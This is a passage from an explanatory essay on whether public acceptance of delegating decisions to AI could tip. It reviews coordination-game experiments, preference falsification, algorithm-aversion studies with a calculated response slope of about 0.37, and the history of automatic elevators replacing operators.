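| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
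| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

With the standard payoffs, the share choosing green never passed 20%, even when almost everybody preferred it. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. At the two lower tipping points, 11 of 12 societies changed. They were slow to reach the tipping point but moved quickly once past it. With the higher reward, the six societies passed it between rounds 7 and 20, although they would have earned most by switching together in round 4.

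In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, the researchers say that the poll and the public information together freed ten of twelve societies. The figure in the working paper is nine.

The model's 96% success rate covers only the first four rows of the table, where it predicted 23 of 24 outcomes. It missed the society that stayed with blue at a tipping point of 23%. No condition set the tipping point between 30% and 43%, so the exact figure of 35% rests more on the model than on the data. In the other five conditions, the tipping point of 43% alone would have implied no change, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues explain this by a rise in γ, which they put at 345% for the poll. But they inferred that rise from how the societies behaved, so the model only describes the outcomes in these conditions after the fact.

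The researchers designed the payoffs so that both all-blue and all-green were stable, which created a tipping point, but they could not control whether people would cross it. The standard societies show that common knowledge of a near-unanimous preference may not be enough to make them do so.

### Penalties, polls and leaders

In one condition, each player chose whether a partner who picked the other colour would lose 1, 4 or 7 points per opponent. Low penalties would have helped the society to change, but the average penalty rose over time, and five of the six societies stayed with a colour that hardly anyone wanted. Among those still choosing blue, players who preferred green were no more lenient than players who preferred blue. They set slightly higher penalties (3.1 points against 2.7), though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Raising the penalty discouraged others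 from causing mismatches, and players were especially likely to raise it after losing many points in one themselves.

Something similar could happen in a hospital where most doctors now think software should decide which scans need urgent attention. A doctor who agrees may still criticise a colleague for relying on the software, because disputes over who checked what make the whole department's work harder. The same could happen in a department that has handed the task over and then lost confidence in the software, if colleagues treat anyone who insists on reading every scan as a nuisance. This kind of trap applies mainly to delegation that others can see, so it applies less to chatbots, which people mostly consult in private.

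The poll was among the most effective remedies. In round 14, when about three quarters of players were likely to prefer green, the software asked everyone, at no cost to them, which colour they would like the others to choose from then on, and showed them the totals before their next choice. Since the players already knew roughly how many of them preferred green, much of the poll's effect probably came from giving them a moment to switch together. Sweden set such a moment by decree when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right at 05:00 on 3 September 1967. Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, warns against generalising from that case, because drivers only want to be on the same side as everyone else and don't otherwise care which side it is.

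Faster information did not help. When players saw the society's totals at the end of each round instead of one round later, only one society in six changed, and the others made fewer attempts than under the standard rules. Would-be leaders mostly learned from the totals that they were alone. A live count of how many people approve of AI decisions could likewise discourage whichever side is in the minority.

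Rewarding the four players who had chosen the winning colour for longest produced leaders in all six societies, but only three societies changed. The reward didn't encourage the slightly more cautious players whom the leaders needed to join them next. Across all conditions, players who tried to start a change tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies where the change succeeded.

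Results from groups of 20 may not carry over to a country. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) raise this doubt about norm experiments in general in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*. Each player in this experiment made up a twentieth of society and could reasonably hope to influence the rest, whereas one citizen among millions can hardly expect to make a change happen even one round sooner. If everyone's γ is close to zero, all personal thresholds lie near the tipping point and nobody starts the change. Citizens may therefore find national norms about AI harder to shift than the table suggests, unless organisations such as unions, professional bodies or large employers move first.

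### When people hide what they think

The players knew how preferences were changing. People outside the laboratory often don't know this, because those who privately want change have a reason to deny it. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misstate their preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Citizens hid their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible to other citizens. Opposition could then grow explosively once enough people lost their fear of showing it. Kuran predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

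A hypothetical clinic can illustrate the mechanism. Ten doctors publicly support a system that decides which patients they see first, though eight would privately like to be rid of it. Two of the eight would object only if the system harmed one of their own patients. The other six would object only after enough colleagues had, with one needing two others, the next needing three, and so on up to seven. In a show of hands, all ten doctors approve of the system. If it then harms a patient of one of the first two doctors, only that doctor objects. If it harms a patient of each, all eight end up objecting. Someone who had seen only the show of hands could not have known that a second complaint would lead six more doctors to object.

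The same chain can run towards acceptance. If the ten doctors publicly insist on deciding everything themselves, while most of them privately think the system decides better, two doctors openly changing their position may be enough to get the rest to do the same. In both cases outsiders would see a sudden change of mind, although most of the doctors had changed their minds long before.

Hidden approval and hidden unease would, however, affect usage figures and public statements differently. Someone who conceals approval of AI can often use it anyway. A manager may let a chatbot rank job applicants and tell colleagues that she ranked them herself. If many managers do this and then begin to admit it, acceptance will seem to leap while the number of decisions left to AI barely changes. Unease is harder to act on in secret, especially if an employer requires staff to use a system. Staff may praise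 the system in meetings and follow its output for years, so that usage figures and public statements both suggest acceptance. If objecting became safe, they could withdraw their approval at once, but use would fall only if they were also free to stop. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them, which is a reason to expect some to express their real views when they get the chance.

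Ordinary surveys about AI don't establish how common either kind of concealment is. People usually answer them in private, and a private answer reveals concealment only when it can be compared with a public one. Nor do these surveys show whether people misjudge one another, because that requires having them guess what others think. In a method described by Andrighetto and Vriens, participants say what they consider fair, what they expect others to do, and what they think others consider fair, and they earn money for accurate guesses about the others. Nurses could answer the same three questions about software that allocates beds. If 60% of them approved of it but their average guess was that 25% of their colleagues did, publishing the true figure might have the same effect as the poll in the laboratory.

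Some people will not admit to a practice even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment avoids asking them directly. A random half of the respondents read four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four and a fifth, such as "I have let a chatbot make a decision at work without telling anyone." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people have done this, though no individual has admitted it. Comparing that figure with the share who admit it openly would measure the concealment. Using a fifth statement about distrusting a system one publicly supports would measure hidden unease in the same way.

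The 2017 draft contrasts its experiment with one by Smerdon and colleagues, in which mistaken beliefs about what others want played a larger part. Their participants did not know whether or how preferences were changing, and many seemed to believe, wrongly, that most of the group still favoured the old choice. Correct information should help most in such a case. In a conformity trap, people already know that others agree with them but are not confident that the others will act.

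### When the choice becomes a badge

Players cared about blue or green only for the money. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested what happens when a choice also signals loyalty. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they formed online groups of about 12 people, either all Democrats or all Republicans. Members played in pairs and earned more if both made the same choice, and each group had at least ten rounds to settle on one option. The researchers then changed the payoffs for about half of each group, who now earned 350 points for choosing the other option whatever their partner did. Everyone else still earned 200 for a match and 50 for a mismatch.

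In some groups, the two options were the symbols @ and #, and the half with unchanged payoffs mostly followed the half with new ones. The spillover, meaning change beyond the share of people whose payoffs had changed, reached 69% of its possible maximum, so roughly 85% of the group chose the new option. In the other groups, the options were pictures of a triumphant Joe Biden and a triumphant Donald Trump. The payoffs were the same as in the symbol groups, but the average spillover was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. Some members chose the option that paid them more while others stayed loyal to their candidate, so the group kept mismatching, which cost everyone money.

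Even giving half the group a strong reason to switch did not start a cascade. Participants with more hostile feelings towards the other side resisted more, and groups had also agreed on their first choice faster with the pictures than with the symbols. If letting AI decide became a mark of one political camp, the other camp might hold out however well the systems worked. Similarly, a scandal that turned one camp against AI might not change the other's view if rejecting AI had become a political mark. Such links can change, as the later reversal between the parties in US opinion on AI suggests. Ehret and colleagues propose weakening the link between identity and choice before trying to change the behaviour, though they know of little evidence on how well this works.

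### When everyone conforms but nothing tips

Even without rival identities, people can differ in ways that prevent a cascade. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr studied this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), using models of female genital cutting. Many families follow the practice partly because they expect other families to want cut wives for their sons. Fieldwork had found that families cared about what others did, yet cutting and non-cutting families lived next door to each other. If conformity alone governed the practice, each community should have settled on either cutting or not cutting.

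The models use the same rule as the threshold model. With some spreads of thresholds, this rule produces no tipping point, even if every person would follow a large enough majority in either direction. Suppose half a population has thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and the other half between 60% and 100%. If 10% adopt, the share rises to 12.5% in the next period, then 15.6%, and eventually 50%. If 90% adopt, the share falls to 87.5%, then 84.4%, and also ends at 50%. The population returns to an even split after any push up or down.

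Efferson and colleagues also asked whom a campaign should convert to get others to follow. Converting the people most open to change does the least to start a cascade, since many of them would have changed anyway. Converting a random sample is never worse and often better. Converting the most resistant people works better still if they respond, but in practice they are less likely to. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic system with enthusiastic volunteers therefore learns little about whether their colleagues will follow. The same is true of a campaign against the system that recruits only people who already distrust it.

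In most of the simulations, though, the choice of target mattered much less than people's initial thresholds. If most people were already open to change, it spread regardless of whom the campaign converted, and if most were resistant, it hardly spread at all. Similarly, in a coordination game experiment presented at the University of Lausanne, differences in participants' preferences in some situations sharply limited what a small intervention could achieve. Where small interventions did tip a group, its members earned less on average than in a comparison condition where tipping failed.

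## Experiments on copying other people's use of algorithms

Participants in the experiments described so far chose names, colours and symbols. People who copy one another in such choices may not do so when deciding whether to rely on an algorithm. Acceptance of delegation can tip only if reluctance to delegate is partly a convention, with people holding back because others do and not only for private reasons such as doubts about accuracy. Several experiments have tested for this influence by changing what people believe about others' use of an algorithm while keeping the algorithm the same.

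### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's despite knowing that the algorithm does better. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes the opposite. In its six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though this preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) also describes a "softer" aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which does better.

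Recent meta-analyses find both aversion to AI and appreciation of it. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people responded to AI about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably than to humans (d = −0.21). *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) found appreciation (d = 0.27) where people think AI is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and aversion (d = −0.50) in all other cases.

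Most of this research concerns the softer form of delegation. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the online tables for the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, only 35 of the 440 results compare a human with an AI that performed better. The average effect in those 35 is −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People also objected more to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), so the overall average probably understates their reluctance to delegate.

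In studies published up to 2023, aversion weakened from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 onwards. This is consistent with reluctance being a convention that faded as more people used AI, but better systems would have the same effect even if people paid no attention to one another. Judgements of AI's competence are no longer negative on average (0.02), while feelings about it still are (−0.17), so doubts about competence may not fully explain the aversion.

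### Regret after an unusual choice

Bogard and Shu (2022), in a chapter of *Three Essays on Norms*, argue that much of what looks like a dislike of algorithms is a dislike of unusual ways of deciding. They draw on Norm Theory (Kahneman and Miller, 1986). If two drivers pick up hitchhikers and both get robbed, most people expect the one who doesn't normally pick them up to feel more regret, because it is easier to imagine that driver having driven past as usual. People tend to avoid choices they expect to regret, so Bogard and Shu expect them to avoid algorithms in fields where humans normally decide, such as university admissions. Earlier studies of algorithm aversion had often chosen those fields.

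To separate dislike of algorithms from dislike of unusual choices, Bogard and Shu asked 1,168 people to read about a patient named Smith, who needed a blood test. Some read that an algorithm nearly always analysed such tests, others that a doctor did. Smith chose either the usual method or the alternative, and the result was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants expected Smith to feel 1.14 points more regret after choosing the unusual method than the usual one, and 0.58 points more after choosing the algorithm than the doctor. They expected an algorithm's mistake to cause 1.72 points more regret than a doctor's where doctors usually did the analysis, but 0.55 points less where algorithms usually did it.

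A second experiment, with 548 people, also asked participants which method they would choose for a test of their own. Among those who expressed a preference, these shares chose the algorithm:

| What participants had read | Doctors usually do the analysis | Algorithms usually do the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor made a mistake | 28% | 76% |
| An algorithm made a mistake | 4% | 44% |

Changing the norm raised the share choosing the algorithm by 40 to 48 percentage points. Bogard and Shu did not calculate a response slope, and their story gave no percentages. If participants took "nearly always" to mean 95% of cases, the share of others using the algorithm differs by 90 points between the two columns, and the average slope is 0.45 after an algorithm's mistake and 0.53 after a doctor's. An average over so wide a range could hardly have exceeded 1, so the slope could still be steeper in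 the middle of the range.

The rows of the table differ almost as much as the columns. If the response followed a straight line, adoption would settle at about 3% among people who had just heard of an algorithm's mistake and about 54% among people who had just heard of a doctor's. News of a serious failure could therefore make acceptance collapse without a tipping point, because everyone hears the same news. Under the same assumption, acceptance would recover as the news faded.

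It is less certain that the norm itself caused these differences. The story about Smith gave an accuracy of 99% for the usual method and no figure for the alternative, so participants may have preferred the usual method because it seemed more reliable. Bogard and Shu acknowledge that people may infer accuracy from a norm. Their fourth experiment therefore used people's existing beliefs about whether it is normal to navigate by Google Maps or by a cab driver's advice. Among 390 participants, those who thought Google Maps was the norm were more likely to choose it. However, people may judge what is normal by their own habits, which would produce the same correlation.

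In the fifth experiment, 911 participants saw forecasts of ten baseball players' performance, labeled as coming from either a talent scout or an algorithm but otherwise identical. They then read that professional teams relied mostly on scouts or mostly on algorithms, and chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Their odds of switching away from the forecaster they had seen were about 6.6 times as high if teams mostly used the other one. Participants may still have reasoned that professional teams use whatever works best.

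A tipping point is possible whether people follow others to avoid regret or because they take others' choices as evidence of quality, since in both cases adoption can lead to more adoption. The motive matters later, because people who copied others for lack of better evidence can stop doing so once they have tried the system themselves. Delegation that has become routine can also survive a visible failure. In the navigation experiment, 72% chose Google Maps after reading that both it and a cab driver had made someone miss a flight, compared with 71% in a separate group that had read about neither failure.

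### The new employee and the AI tool

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) note in *Would I regret being different?* that Bogard and Shu did not explain how using an algorithm becomes the norm. Kornowicz and colleagues asked whether it matters who sets the example. Their 245 participants, all living in the UK, imagined that they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market report. They could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT.

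The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, with eight versions of a story about a new employee. The versions varied whether the firm's usual practice was to ask an analyst or to use AI, whether the employee learned this by watching colleagues or a superior, and whether the employee followed the practice. In every version the client was disappointed with the report, and participants answered five questions about how much regret they felt in the employee's place.

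On a scale from 1 to 5, using AI raised regret by 0.89 points and breaking with the usual practice raised it by 0.25. Kornowicz and colleagues had expected breaking with the usual practice to have the larger effect. Where asking an analyst was usual, regret was 1.14 points higher after using AI than after asking the analyst. Where using AI was usual, this gap was 0.52 points smaller but did not disappear. In Bogard and Shu's blood-test experiment, it had reversed. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the questions about regret were different or because the stakes are higher in medicine. Their story also gave no accuracy figure for either option, so participants had less reason to think that the usual practice was more reliable.

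The norm affected regret almost only among people who had used AI. Their average regret was 4.3 where asking an analyst was usual and 3.9 where using AI was. Among those who had asked the analyst, it was 3.2 and 3.3. Widespread use of AI therefore reduced regret about using it but barely changed regret about asking a person. If this holds elsewhere, regret may help AI to spread but will do little to keep people from going back to human advice. The hysteresis in the threshold model requires people to stay with AI because others do, and a norm cannot produce this if it puts no pressure on those who leave.

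Participants' own explanations suggest that some reluctance to use AI may persist however many people use it, because it is harder to share blame with a chatbot than with an expert. Those who had asked the analyst against the firm's usual practice often blamed the analyst for the poor report. Those who had used AI were more likely to say that it was quicker and easier, or that they had not wanted to bother an expert, which is a weak excuse to give an unhappy client.

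Whether the example came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference. Regret was 0.16 points higher when the example came from a superior (p = 0.106), with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 0.36. The stories differed by only a few words on this point, and Kornowicz et al. think a superior with more obvious status might have had more influence. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on whether an employer should start with managers or with ordinary staff.

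Kornowicz and colleagues also read Bogard and Shu's results as implying that adoption speeds up once a critical mass of peers uses AI. Neither study can establish this, because each compared only a situation where most people used the algorithm with one where most did not. Finding a critical mass would require testing several levels of use in between. Most of the measures were also hypothetical, and expected regret is only one influence on what people do.

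### Paying for help and forecasting a stock

Two experiments examined actual choices to use an algorithm. In the first, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had people solve mazes for money. Participants could pay for help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Learning that others had used it affected their decision more than learning how accurate it was.

Participants who copied others were more engaged in the task and performed better than people who had adopted the algorithm without any information about it. Alexander and colleagues also recorded physiological signs of mental effort, which were low among the uninformed adopters. A practice can therefore spread by imitation without becoming delegation in the strong sense, as long as people monitor the results.

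Judek (2024), *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information on Weak vs. Strong Adoption*, provides the numbers needed to calculate a response slope, which is how much people's use of an algorithm changes with its use by others. In the experiment, run at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany, people recruited online were asked to forecast a stock price over ten periods. The results cover the 254 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Participants could see the stock's earlier price movements and how a closely related stock moved afterwards. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $1.67. Before starting, each participant chose once, with no option to change, whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's would determine the bonus. Those who chose the algorithm were delegating, although very little money was at stake.

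All participants learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the actual price in six cases out of ten. Half also learned that 36% of people in an earlier survey had used it, while the other half learned that 71% had. Both figures were true because Judek had tried the task on 29 people and divided them by how much they liked dealing with technology. The more enthusiastic half had used the algorithm less.

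Of the participants who saw the lower figure, 52% chose the algorithm, compared with 65% of those who saw the higher one (p = 0.03). The forecasts of those who declined it were off by 18.5% on average, while the algorithm's were off by 8.6%. The effect of the social information was roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which is ordinary for this field. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found an overall effect of 0.23.

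Judek concludes that news of high adoption reduces algorithm aversion. But every participant saw either a high or a low adoption figure, so there is no baseline group that saw neither. The two groups may have differed only because the low figure put some participants off, and not because the high figure persuaded anyone. The experiment shows only that people who see different levels of adoption choose differently, so it is equally relevant to acceptance and rejection.

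Forty-one percent of Judek's participants turned the algorithm down and relied on their own forecasts. Logg and colleagues had found that appreciation of algorithms weakens when the alternative is a person's own forecast rather than an expert's. This may explain why so many refused, even though an MIT Sloan article about the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues gives stock forecasting as an example of a task for which people readily choose AI over human experts.

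### A response slope of about 0.37

Judek does not calculate a response slope, but the figures allow it. The two groups saw adoption levels that differed by 35.7 percentage points, and their own choices differed by 13.4 points. The slope is therefore 13.4 divided by 35.7, or 0.37, whereas a tipping point requires a slope above 1 at some level of adoption.

If the response follows a straight line through the two results, the share who adopt after seeing a share x adopt is

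F(x) = 0.386 + 0.375x.

Adoption settles where F(x) = x, which is at 0.386/(1 − 0.375), or about 62%. If adoption started at 10%, it would rise to 42% in the next period, then 54% and 59%. If it started at 100%, it would fall to 76%, 67% and 64%. This is the only equilibrium, so a campaign or scandal could change the level of adoption permanently only if it changed how people respond.

If something other than imitation, such as a more accurate algorithm, raised adoption by ten points, imitation would bring the total rise to 16 points. Likewise, a loss of confidence that directly lowered adoption by ten points would end up lowering it by 16. The slope is uncertain because each group had only 127 people. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.04, which is almost no imitation, to 0.71, at which the same ten-point change would grow to about 35 points unless adoption reached 0% or 100% first. The slope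 was also below 1 in each subgroup that Judek reports, from about 0.2 among men to 0.5 among people with little affinity for technology.

The straight line is the weakest part of this calculation, because two points cannot show the shape of a curve. More than 36% of people chose the algorithm after hearing that 36% had used it, and fewer than 71% chose it after hearing that 71% had. If the response changes smoothly, adoption therefore has a stable level somewhere between 36% and 71%, though the shortfall at 71% is small enough to be due to chance. There could also be tipping points outside that range. If only 5% of people chose the algorithm after hearing that 10% had used it, for example, there would be a tipping point between 10% and 36%, and adoption that started below it would stay low. Similarly, if 95% chose it after hearing that 90% had, there would be a tipping point between 71% and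 90%. Repeating the experiment with figures of 10% and 90% would test both possibilities.

### Beyond a private task

Judek's experiment took place on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants knew only the algorithm's past accuracy. People have since gained far more experience of AI, and those who have seen a system work may depend less on other people's choices. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated how many people were in a photograph, then revised their answers after receiving advice. In the first experiment, participants moved further towards the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as the average guess of 5,000 people, especially when the photograph was hard to judge.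 People can thus copy others in deciding whether to consult an algorithm and still trust its answer over other people's.

In the third experiment, making half of the advice twice the correct number lowered the weight people gave to advice by about 11 percentage points when it came from the crowd and by more than 14 when it came from the algorithm. Users who find errors themselves may therefore turn away from a system without waiting for others to do so, which would change the level at which adoption settles even if the response slope stayed the same.

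Judek's participants also risked very little. Another experiment at Ostfalia, by Spiwoks and other researchers, found that algorithm aversion became more frequent as the consequences of a decision grew more serious. This suggests that fewer people would rely on an algorithm to choose a medical treatment than to forecast a stock price, but it does not show whether they would be more or less influenced by what others did. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, by Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, reports five studies in which people showed less aversion when they decided jointly than when they decided alone, because they put more value on a neutral adviser. A couple choosing a mortgage might accept an algorithm's recommendation that either of them would have rejected alone.

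The stock experiment may differ most from everyday life in that nobody could disapprove of anyone else's choice. Penalties for deviating helped create the tipping points in the experiment with blue and green, and people who use AI at work also face penalties. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found across four experiments with 4,439 people that AI users expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others did. In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), the same researchers found that participants who did not use AI were less willing to hire people who did.

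If the penalty comes mainly from people who don't use AI, it shrinks as AI spreads. An applicant who admits to using AI would face a non-user in four out of five interviews when 20% of interviewers use it, but in only one out of five when 80% do. Each new user then makes it safer for the next person to admit to using AI, which could make the response slope for open use steeper than the 0.37 found for a private choice. The same process could run in reverse if interviewers gave up AI and began to look down on people who still used it.

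## Elevators without operators, 1890s to 1960s

Passengers in an automatic elevator let a machine choose the stops and close the doors. Until the 1950s, large buildings usually paid an operator to do this. In the popular account, the change sounds like a tipping point in acceptance. Henn's 2015 report for the American radio network NPR, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and walked out again. In 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million people from work, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers then won the public over by running advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and by fitting elevators with a recorded voice, a red stop button and a telephone. On this account, people took more than 50 years to accept a machine that already worked.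 The precedent interested Google's designers of self-driving cars.

The anecdote about passengers walking out comes from Lee Gray, an architectural historian. His technical history of these machines suggests a simpler reason for much of the delay. The elevators of 1900 could not have served a busy office building without an operator, and systems that could do so spread only from about 1950.

### What the early systems could not do

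Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, published in the trade magazine *Elevator World*, begins with an 1886 patent for an elevator that required a passenger to hold a button down until the car reached the right floor. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design needed only one push and had a separate button for each floor. But while anyone stood in the car, a switch under its floor disabled the landing buttons, so the elevator served one passenger or group at a time. Cyprien Mailloux, who obtained two patents in 1895, wanted an elevator that "unskilled persons" could run, especially in private houses.

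Private houses were the first to get such elevators, followed by small apartment buildings. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves, and the car answered one call at a time. Gray explains in a later part of the series that the car stopped reliably level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. If each trip took a minute, one car could carry only 60 people or groups an hour, far too few for an office tower at nine in the morning.

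In the early 1920s, engineers found a way to stop fast elevator cars level with the floor. Three engineers at the manufacturer Otis then developed what became known as collective control, and applied for patents on it in 1925. The system registered every call and stopped the car for all passengers going the same way. Where several cars ran side by side, only one answered each call. Otis offered the system both with and without an operator.

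| System | What it did automatically | What people still did | Where it was suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push button, from the 1890s | Took one passenger or group to a chosen floor | Passengers worked the doors and waited their turn | Private houses, small apartment buildings |
| Dual control, by 1926 | The same, but only in quiet periods | An operator drove the car in the rush hours | A stopgap for busier buildings |
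| Collective control without an operator, mid-1920s | Stopped for everyone going the same way | Passengers worked the doors | Apartment buildings and others with light traffic |
| Collective control with an operator, mid-1920s | Stopped for everyone going the same way and opened the doors | The operator pressed the floor buttons and closed the doors | Busy office buildings |
| Fully automatic, about 1950 | Managed the stops and the doors | Passengers pressed a button | Busy office buildings |

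Doors seem to have been one of the obstacles. Power-operated doors existed in the mid-1920s, but Otis left them out of the version without an operator. Gray suspects they weren't yet safe enough to use unattended. A passage by the Otis engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted on The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950. He presumably means the first for a busy commercial building, since private houses had had simpler ones for decades.

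Even in 1950, some people in the industry doubted that the new elevators would work. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, wrote in a patent application that May that they were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. According to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, Shirley wanted to move the operators to a console in the lobby, where they would watch the cars on closed-circuit television, ask passengers for their floors and send the cars off. Operators' work also included skipping floors when the car was full, so a machine that replaced them needed a way to detect a full car. In 1953 the engineer Charles Lerch proposed a floor of spring-mounted panels that would register how much of it was occupied.

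By then, many office workers had been riding for years in cars that stopped automatically, though an operator still pressed the buttons and closed the doors. Otis had advertised push-button control in 1926 as "safer and surer than human hands and heads", but its version for busy buildings still had an operator. Passengers therefore relied on automatic control long before most of them had to ride without an operator.

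### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and maintenance workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, reports an estimated $100 million loss to the economy, while Henn reports the same figure as lost taxes. Automatic elevators were still rare, so the strike showed owners how much they depended on their operators. It is much weaker evidence that passengers changed their minds about riding without an operator.

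Many people stayed away for reasons other than the stairs. A quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because of what Freeman calls "an unwritten law" to respect picket lines, and presumably would have done so even if every elevator had been automatic.

New York's elevator operators and other building workers had struck before, in the garment district in 1934 and across the city in 1936. The 1936 strike lasted for weeks and hit apartment buildings especially hard, yet many tenants took the operators' side. Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society* recounts that tenants in one large complex wrote to the landlord in support of the strikers and only narrowly voted down a motion to withhold rent. By then, operatorless elevators with collective control had been on sale for apartment buildings for about ten years. New York still had tens of thousands of operators in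 1950, which suggests that one strike was not enough to turn opinion against them.

The 1945 strike ended after six days, when Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. According to 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, the union's own account, the settlement included a ten-year peace agreement. The threat of another strike therefore receded just as fully automatic elevators came onto the market, although the favourable terms may have made operators more expensive to keep. In 1953, manufacturers named Chicago, not New York, as the leading city for fully automatic elevators in office buildings.

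### How fast the operators went

The best figures for New York come from Thomas Shortman, president of the operators' union, who said the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in late 1963, according to Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). That is a fall of 71%, or about 9% a year on average. Two counts cannot show whether the fall was steady or came mostly in a few years, but 10,000 people still had the job more than a decade after the new systems appeared.

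By 1960, builders rarely installed an elevator that needed an operator. The number of operators fell more slowly because existing elevators needed operators until their owners paid to convert them. The Empire State Building, which had 74 elevators and 100 operators, was about to start its conversion when Shortman gave his figures.

Its management planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and dismiss 65 operators, and expected to recover the cost within five years. If the savings came from wages alone, each dismissed operator must have cost at least $6,150 a year. In 1927, an Otis representative had told a convention of building owners that running two apartment-house elevators around the clock took four operators and about $4,000 a year, or $1,000 per operator. The two buildings were very different and the figures are not adjusted for inflation, but a sixfold rise in the cost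 of an operator would have made conversion far more attractive.

### Nervous passengers

Some of the reluctance was real. In the summer of 1954, the manufacturer Westinghouse demonstrated a talking elevator in a new Manhattan office building. *The New Yorker* reported that the public remained "leery" of self-service elevators, though its own writer preferred the talking elevator to an operator who chatted. Most elevators in the city's big new buildings could already run by themselves, the magazine wrote, but owners would keep operators in them until they thought tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. The report, which Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes at length, is the best evidence that acceptance held the change back, because owners in these buildings were still paying operators after the technology was ready.

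The Westinghouse system played recorded messages from a tape machine, and Otis introduced a rival in 1955. If a passenger pressed the red emergency button, a voice explained why the car had stopped and how to restart it. After a mechanical failure, it asked passengers to ring the alarm bell for an engineer. One message began "Be calm". Besides calming people, the voice kept traffic moving by reminding them to choose a floor or let go of the door, as operators would otherwise have had to do. *The New Yorker* predicted that owners would switch the voice off once passengers were used to the new cars.

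The operators' unions tried to use the unease to their advantage. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces a newspaper report on Local 65, which represented 4,000 operators and starters, the staff who dispatched the cars. Its president, Martin Dwyer, told tenants that automatic elevators would not lower their rent, and that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and murders in apartment houses. Some operators carried badges and had certain police powers.

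Passengers still feared crime after the operators were gone. The 1963 report describes young women in New York who refused to board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. In Granovetter's terms, they had a threshold of about six, but they feared being alone with a stranger and may not have been worried about the machine itself. There were no police figures showing that crime had risen with automatic elevators. Some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars for the doorman to watch, which restored part of the protection passengers had lost with the operators.

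### The owners' decision

Owners chose the elevators, and passengers who disliked the new ones could only complain, take the stairs or move out. Tenants had some influence because they paid the rent, which is why owners worried about their nerves and the Chicago union addressed its campaign to them. Neither Gray's articles nor the press reports mention a poll of passengers, and the number of people who rode in automatic elevators is weak evidence of how many approved of them, since most had no other practical way up.

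The evidence for office buildings fits a delay in the technology, which owners adopted to save on wages once it was available. Passenger refusal can hardly explain the half-century delay, because manufacturers could not yet supply automatic elevators suitable for these buildings. Passengers' unease probably delayed the dismissal of operators in some buildings in the early 1950s, perhaps by a few years.

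The delay in apartment buildings is harder to explain, because a suitable system had been available since the mid-1920s and many owners still kept paying operators. Tenants may have valued the service and the protection, or wages may have been too low to justify replacing elevators that still worked. The Depression also left owners with little money to invest. Reluctance to ride alone may have caused some of the delay, but nobody recorded enough to separate it from the other causes.

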